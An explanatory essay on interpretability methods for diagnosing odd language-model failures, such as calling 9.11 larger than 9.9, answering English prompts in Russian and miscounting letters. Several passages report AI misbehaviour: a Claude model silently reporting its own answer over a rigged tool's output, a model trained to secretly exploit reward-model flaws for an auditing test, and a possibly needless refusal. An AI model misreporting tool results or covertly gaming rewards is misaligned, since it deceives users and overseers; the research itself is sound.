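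A high score for a description is also weak evidence that the description is right if the test can be passed without reading it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines a common test in which a language model is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the described feature. On stored tests for features in GPT-2 Small, a rule that ignored the description and only checked whether the middle token was marked scored higher than the language models did. The language models seldom followed this shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so their scores may still be meaningful.

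Choi and colleagues used a different test, in which a simulator predicts activations from the description. The same paper reports that simulation scores were higher on stored snippets than on natural text for 44 of 49 features, although the two also differed in length. If descriptions look better on selected passages, they may be less reliable on an unusual input such as a bare question about two decimals.

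A label for a group of neurons predicts when those neurons should affect the answer, so researchers can test it by changing the numbers in the question. If the neurons affect the answer by treating numbers as Bible verses, they should push the model harder towards 9.11 than towards 170.11, which can't be a verse. If they push equally hard in both cases, "verse" is probably too narrow a label.

### Several explanations for one result

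Different explanations can pass the same intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

These formulas give the same output for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers searched the network for two candidate procedures and found 159 ways to match the steps to its neurons, including at least one for each procedure. In every match, changing the neurons assigned to a step had exactly the same effect on the output as changing that step in the procedure.

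They also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR without the rest. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. These tests are stricter than the one in the Bible-verse experiment, where accuracy only had to improve.

When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more, so we can't tell from this study how many explanations its behaviour allows. Some of the 85 parts may also differ only in trivial ways. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there has to show why.

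One pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable for a developer who only wants the chatbot to compare decimals correctly, but it doesn't support the claim that Bible verses caused the error. If the neurons really represent positions in numbered lists, switching them off might fix the error just as well, but removing the Bible from the training data would not.

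To choose between two explanations, we need a result that is much more likely under one than the other. Suppose zeroing the neurons has an 80% chance of improving accuracy if the verse explanation is right, and a 70% chance if the numbered-list explanation is right. An improvement then multiplies the odds in favour of the verse explanation by 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, so even odds become about 53 to 47.

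Suppose zeroing the neurons corrects 9.8 versus 9.11 but has no effect on 170.8 versus 170.11. If this result has an 80% chance under the verse explanation and a 10% chance under the list explanation, it multiplies the odds in favor of the verse explanation by eight, so even odds become about 89 to 11. These percentages are invented, but they show why one well-chosen test can provide more evidence than many repetitions of an ambiguous one.

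### The best of many concepts

Monitor makes it easy to try many concepts, and the best result from a long search will usually look better than it is. Suppose a researcher switches off the neurons for each of 100 concepts, none of them connected to decimals. Switching off each set still changes accuracy a little, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 100 would improve accuracy by about 10 points, but this improvement would tend to disappear on new questions.

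If the concepts' effects on accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points, the best concept would improve accuracy by about 20 points, close to the 21 points for Bible verses. The random sets of neurons in that experiment varied much less, scoring between 54% and 57%. But sets of neurons that share a concept probably vary more than random ones, because their neurons tend to be active together. Reporting the score of every concept tried would show whether the improvement for Bible verses is unusually large.

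Testing the chosen concept on new questions also helps, provided they differ in more than the numbers. Erramilli used separate prompts to choose the heads in Qwen, confirm their effect and run the final tests, and he fixed his choices before measuring the final results. An audit of his GPT-2 experiment found that an early version of the scoring had accidentally used the results to choose a different intervention for each prompt. He corrected this before looking at the test data.

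### Answers that a repair breaks

A repair's gain in accuracy is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it spoils. In the Bible-verse experiment, accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Out of every 100 questions, the repair could have corrected 21 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 35 and spoiled 14. In the second case, the neurons would also be helping with many comparisons, so calling them a mere distraction would be misleading.

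Erramilli's *ObserverBench* tests whether an estimate of what happens inside a model helps people choose a good intervention. An estimate can be accurate on average without helping them do so. In one task, the aim was to switch off a group of attention heads in GPT-2 Small so that the right name's lead fell by a set amount. A method that accounted for interactions between heads predicted each group's average effect with 19% less error than a method that simply added the heads' separate effects, but the groups it chose were no better.

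The reason was variation between prompts. If the target is to lower the lead by 1, a group that lowers it by 1 on every prompt hits the target. A group that lowers it by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the others has the same average effect but misses by 1 every time. When Erramilli trained the method to predict these misses directly, the groups it chose for that target missed by 18.5% less.

He also tested leaving the model alone. For a target of 1, the improved method did 10.9% better than doing nothing. For a target of 0.5, it did 46.2% worse. Researchers who compare ablations only with each other could fail to notice when all of them make the model worse.

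In another task, a probe on Qwen's activations perfectly separated requests that a user's permissions allowed from requests that exceeded them. But the model's output scores led to better decisions about which requests to block when both methods accounted for how serious each request was. An internal diagnosis of the decimal error should be tested against other predictors in the same way. If the prompt's format and the lengths of the two numbers predict Llama's mistakes as well as the activity of the verse neurons does, measuring those neurons adds little.

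*ObserverBench* is one researcher's work on a few narrow tasks. It measures whether an explanation is useful for making decisions, so an explanation could score well and still misdescribe the cause.

### Repairs where the cause is known

Ablation is still useful despite these problems. If researchers only observed that verse neurons were more active when the model was wrong, the prompt's format might have caused both the activity and the error. In an ablation, they change the neurons' activity while keeping the prompt and the weights the same, so the format can't explain why the answer changed. This is strong evidence that the neurons affect the answer, though it doesn't show what they represent.

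Researchers can also check the whole procedure on a model whose training data contains a known irrelevant cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%.

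The researchers identified 67 sparse autoencoder features behind the classifier's decisions and examined the text that activated each one most strongly. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to a person's profession and set them to zero. They call this method SHIFT.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
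| 55 features removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the lowest accuracy among four groups, which are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Removing the features raised the match with profession by 26.6 points, which closed 86% of the gap between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. The match with gender fell almost to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender.

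This result is much better evidence about a cause than the Bible-verse result. Marks and colleagues knew what the irrelevant cue was and had labels for it, so they could confirm that its influence fell while accuracy on the intended task rose. They also chose the features without using the balanced labels. A shift towards answering "nurse" couldn't have produced the improvement, because it would have helped male nurses at the expense of female professors, leaving the worst group's accuracy low.

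However, the researchers who decided which features were irrelevant had created the gender cue themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone without that knowledge might have kept a few of the 55 features or removed others that the classifier needed.

The neuron result is less encouraging for Monitor. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that almost none of the neurons in this classifier were interpretable, so the researchers gave up on the version of SHIFT that used them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, the repair was only about half as effective. But 55 may have been too few, since they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same model's performance on a grammar task. Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits in a larger model with a better attribution method.

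Other researchers have turned this approach into a standard test. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes its use in SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. The test uses biased data to find features linked to a known irrelevant cue, removes them and checks whether accuracy on the intended task improves. A score of 1 means that removing the features eliminated all of the bias.

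A similar check uses models with a mechanism that researchers built in, so they can compare a method's explanation with the correct one. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) tests its methods on planted interactions and on models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer. The paper acknowledges that natural mechanisms may be less sparse than the planted ones.

Nobody seems to have tested the search for Bible-verse neurons on models where the cause of the error is known. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of Llama to compare decimals as if they were verse numbers, and another to compare them as if they were software versions. Someone who didn't know which copy was which would then use Monitor to diagnose both. If they found "Bible verses" in both, the original diagnosis would be much less credible. If they told the two apart, we would have more reason to trust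 it, although a planted cause is probably easier to find than a natural one.

### A checklist for judging a diagnosis

A diagnosis based on a repair deserves more confidence if the researchers:

- chose the units on one set of questions, tested them on others with different numbers, wording and order, and reported every concept they tried;
- compared the units with an equal number from the same layers that were about as active on the same questions, using averages as well as zeros;
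- corrected the error by removing the units' activity from a failing run, and produced it by adding that activity to a correct run;
- counted the answers that the repair spoiled, and checked both unrelated tasks and the tasks that the units' label says should suffer;
- identified the most plausible rival explanation and ran a test for which the two predict different results.

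## Applying the method to other surprising failures

Other failures look as strange as the decimal error. Models have answered English questions in Russian, miscounted the letters in short words and failed when asked to repeat one word many times. Researchers have used much the same tools to look for the causes. Some researchers worked for the company that had trained the model, so they could also search its training data.

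### English questions, Russian answers

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. To find out why, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in a few short passages of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains the method and the investigation.

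An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one vector, h, from the residual stream and writes a description of it, z. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction R(z). At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. After that, the method needed no examples of correct descriptions.

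They scored an NLA by how much of the variation between activations survives the round trip:

score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

If that average squared distance is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions preserved most of the variation.

When the researchers applied the NLA to a prompt that the model had answered in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a Russian speaker writing in English, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious Russian cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

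They then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This makes it unlikely that the NLA simply mentions foreign languages often.

Little in the prompts explained such a persistent guess, so the researchers suspected a defect in the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated non-English prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from small cues, because a correct guess would help it predict the reply. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

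This is stronger evidence than the Bible-verse experiment, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about the data that could have been false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report removing the faulty pairs and retraining the model, so they haven't shown that these pairs account for all the switching. It would also help to know whether the model switched most often to the languages that were most common in the faulty data.

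A similar search would be harder for the decimal error. An English prompt with a Russian reply is easy to recognize as a mistake, but a Bible verse or a list of software releases isn't a mistake at all.

### Descriptions that are partly false

NLA descriptions can be wrong even about the text the model is reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, includes a description that refers to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. The rate of such false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

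False details can persist in a description because they may still help the reconstructor. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions, but the name still conveyed that the text was about Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most, and removing false but related ones harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

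Researchers can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they can't check a claim about the model's internal processing this way. The verbalizer is itself a language model and may add its own associations. If an NLA mentioned scripture at the token "11" in the decimal question, the link between 9.11 and a verse might come from the verbalizer.

Editing the description offers a partial test. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits in the description of an activation from an unfinished rhyme. They reconstructed a vector from each version and took the difference, Δ. They then added this difference to the original activation,

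h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. The model's next line now often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

For decimals, researchers could change "chapter and verse" to "decimal number" in a description and test whether the wrong token's lead falls more than with random vectors of the same size. Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders could try this.

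The study also covers a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that number. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

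The two methods agree, but the evidence comes from one conversation, and the researchers don't report changing those features to see whether the model would give 492. An easy further check would be to give the model a problem it can't solve without the tool. If it normally relies on an answer it has already computed, it should report the tool's number in this case.

### Goblins in the training rewards

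OpenAI traced another odd habit to training, but reported no analysis of activations. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after GPT-5.1 launched.

The first useful clue was that the goblins appeared mostly under one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread the mentions more evenly across personalities.

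OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only with them. OpenAI thinks the words spread partly because it reused the models' own replies as fine-tuning data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

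The comparison doesn't completely isolate the word, because replies with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could replace "little goblin" with "little bug" in a reply and score it again.

Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. This confirms that the personality produced many of them, but not that the reward had taught the habit. The company also removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often, so developers instructed it not to mention them in the coding tool Codex. The account gives no results for a model trained without the reward from the start.

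Even so, the reward explains the habit better than a set of "goblin neurons" would. Switching off such neurons might have removed the word from one model, but the reward could have produced the same habit in the next. OpenAI could examine the reward because the company had designed it and kept the scored replies. There is no sign that a particular reward favoured 9.11 in the decimal error, and Sandoval found the error in a Llama model that had not been instruction-tuned.

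### When a model should say it doesn't know

A model can also give a false answer because it lacks the right one. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

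The Anthropic team that traced 36 + 59 in this model also looked for the source of this difference. It found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when someone asks the chatbot a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the familiar-name features, so the model says he plays basketball. The model declines to name Michael Batkin's sport because his name is unfamiliar and the "can't answer" features stay active.

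Karpathy's name falls between these cases. It activated several of the familiarity features, though less strongly than Jordan's did, and they reduced the model's default tendency to decline. The model couldn't recall a paper by him and apparently guessed a well-known one in his field.

The team tested this by both raising and suppressing the known-answer features. Raising them in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them strongly in the Karpathy question eventually made it decline to answer. This evidence is better than a repair alone because the team could produce the error as well as remove it. Other researchers found similar directions with sparse autoencoders, and could also make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

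Raising the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. These results suggest that the features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Suppressing the known-answer features stops the false answer but can't supply a real paper. Llama may have made the opposite mistake when it refused to say who the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini is. Raising the features for familiar names would help test this. If Llama then described his work correctly, the refusal was blocking information it had, but if it invented a biography, the refusal was the better reply.

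### Words the model can't see into

Sometimes the missing information is about a token itself. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-3 models couldn't repeat certain strings, now called glitch tokens, and answered with unrelated words or evasions. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", and several were the usernames of prolific Reddit users. The usual explanation is that the names were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, so each got its own token, but rare in the text used to train the model, so the model learned almost nothing about them. The remedy is to change the vocabulary or the training text, since there is no interfering neuron to switch off.

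A milder version of the problem occurs with ordinary words, because a token doesn't display its letters. This is a common explanation for why models miscount the r's in "strawberry". Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, studied how four models with about 7 billion parameters recover those letters. Given a few examples, Llama 3 8B perfectly spelled 94% of the test tokens, which were all lowercase words or word fragments of at least five letters.

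Probes showed that most of this spelling isn't in the token's starting vector. For Llama and two of the other models, a probe on that vector identified the first letter more than 80% of the time, but did worse on each later letter. Probes on the upper layers identified every letter almost perfectly. In Llama, probe accuracy rose sharply just under halfway up the network. In three of the four models, the layer where accuracy rose sharply was also the one that attended most to the word being spelled.

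To predict the third letter, Hiraoka and Inui read the activations after the model had already received the first two. A model asked for an immediate count isn't given any letters first, so these results don't show that it has every letter available when it needs to count. Spelling the word first should make counting easier, just as writing 9.9 as 9.90 helps with decimals, because both put the necessary information into the text.

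A reader's comment on Transluce's launch announcement suggests a different cause. Llama answered zero when the reader asked "How many rs are in berry?" Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The reader noted that this was similar to the fix for the 9.8 and 9.11 comparison.

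This is one answer to one prompt, without controls. The rupee explanation is plausible because the question contains "rs", and it's easy to test without intervening on any neurons. Asking "How many times does the letter r appear in berry?" removes the abbreviation. If Llama still answered zero, rupees would be an unlikely cause.

Researchers should also try the repair on words with different numbers of r's, such as "apple" (none), "bear" (one) and "strawberry" (three). If suppressing the rupee neurons made Llama answer two for all of them, the repair would have changed the number it tends to give without improving its counting. If the neurons interfere because of "rs", suppressing them shouldn't help Llama count the l's in "hello".

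A third possibility is that the model has the right count but doesn't use it. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) cites a letter-counting study of Llama and Qwen models by Datta and colleagues (2026). They found the correct count in early layers, but later layers suppressed it.

### Counting ten apples

Counting whole words avoids the spelling problem, but models still get it wrong. Venkatesh gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The other two, both larger Qwen models, answered correctly. Putting commas between the words corrected two of the three wrong answers, so format affects the answer here, as it does for decimals.

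Venkatesh trained probes on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words to test whether the models had the right count internally. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the starting vectors. The logit lens showed that 8 became the top prediction in layer 14 of 16, right after that layer's MLP added its output. In all three failing models, the final switch to the wrong answer came from an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the layers. Zeroing that MLP's output changed the wrong answer. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and that one late MLP overwrites it.

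The probe could simply be reading the length of the prompt, because every extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer. Results from a second task support this suspicion. The models had to count the apples in a list of nine apples and one banana. All five failed when spaces separated the words, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10, the length of the list. Training the probes on prompts where the number of apples and the total length vary independently would show which of the two they read.

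The word "overwrites" also fits Llama-3.2-3B better than Llama-3.2-1B. In the 1B model, 12 was leading just before layer 14's MLP, so the MLP replaced one wrong answer with another. In the 3B model, the correct 10 led after layers 24 and 25, and layer 26's MLP then restored 14. Even in the 3B model, a repair that produced 10 would be much better evidence than a change in the wrong answer.

This study is a useful comparison for the decimal error because it finds a late component that pushes towards a fixed answer, without assigning that component a concept. The MLP didn't have this effect when the repeated tokens were digits.

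### Repeating one word hundreds of times

Some models, when a user asks them to keep repeating a word, start to produce unrelated text after many repetitions. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is normally the sink. Attention heads can direct attention there when they don't need it elsewhere, which seems to help models write fluently.

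The model creates the sink in two steps. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest. A neuron in a later layer then responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's residual stream, and heads in the following layers attend to it strongly.

The first step goes wrong on repeated words because an attention head takes a weighted average. The first token has nothing before it, so the average contains only that token's own vector, v. Now suppose that k other tokens, with vectors that average p, come before n copies of one word. If the head weights all of them equally, its output at the last copy is

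(k p + n v) / (k + n).

With 10 earlier tokens and 500 copies, v makes up 98% of this average. This is almost the same result as for a single copy of the word at the start of a text, so the model marks the repeated word as if it were the first token. Position doesn't prevent this, because these models use it only to calculate the attention weights, so the vectors being averaged don't contain it. Real attention heads don't weight all tokens equally, but Yona and colleagues prove that the last copy's representation still approaches that of a single token as the number of copies grows.

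They checked the mechanism by zeroing the suspected neurons in Llama 2. The unusually large values shrank at both the first token and the repeated ones, as the explanation predicts. They found similar patterns in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral.

The explanation also predicted a new failure. If the first layer can't distinguish the first token from anything that produces a similar average, a sequence of different but similar tokens should also create false sinks. The researchers constructed such sequences and found that they did. They report that a targeted correction fixed both problems without harming the model's other abilities. This is the best-supported diagnosis among these cases because it combines a mathematical reason, an ablation, results from several models and a successful new prediction.

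Attention sinks probably don't explain why models miscount ten apples. With equal attention weights and a dozen tokens before the list, the ten copies of "apple" would make up only 45% of the average. Venkatesh also found no collapse of attention on the repeated words, though the published figures compare the list of ten apples with the list containing a banana. Llama-3.2-1B miscounted both, so a comparison with a list it counted correctly would be more useful.

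### Where tracing individual units has worked

The table groups the cases by the most likely type of cause. Some could belong in more than one group, and the decimal error is listed under interfering concepts only on the basis of the proposed Bible-verse diagnosis.

| Type of cause | Failure | Main evidence | Did examining units or activations find the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data or rewards | Replies in the wrong language | NLA descriptions, then matching training data | It suggested where to look, and the data supplied the confirmation |
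| Bad data or rewards | Goblins in metaphors | Reward scores and frequency of the words | OpenAI didn't report trying |
| Interfering concept | 9.11 called larger than 9.9 | Accuracy rose after switching off 500 neurons | It found neurons that affect the answer, but their role is uncertain |
| Interfering concept | No r's in "berry" | One corrected answer | Not established |
| Missing information | A paper credited to the wrong author | Researchers raised and suppressed features | Yes, for why the model didn't decline |
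| Missing information | Glitch tokens | Mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's | The explanation lies in the text |
| Architecture | Breakdown on repeated words | Proof, ablation and a new prediction | Yes |

I leave the ten-apple error out because its cause could be either interference or a missing count.

Tracing units has worked best where researchers could describe what a component does and use that description to predict new behaviour. In the repeated-word case, the neuron enlarges the vector of a marked token, an explanation that doesn't depend on a label such as "Bible verse". The explanation of the familiarity features does rely on labels, but those labels predicted both when the model would invent an answer and when it would decline. Nobody has yet met this standard for interfering concepts.

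When bad data causes a failure, looking inside the model can save time by suggesting what to search for, but investigators still have to search the data.

Published cases are also mostly successes. Researchers seldom write about failures they couldn't explain, and the reader who suppressed the rupee neurons would have had little reason to post about it if the count had stayed at zero. To estimate how often a method works, we need cases that people choose before knowing the result.

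Anthropic ran a test of this kind on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers had first trained the model on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws secretly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

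The NLA was a clear improvement, but it still failed at least 85% of the time on a cause that researchers had planted. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's individual habits but never the reward models that connected them. When agents could search the pretraining text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Adding an NLA gave them no advantage in that version of the test.
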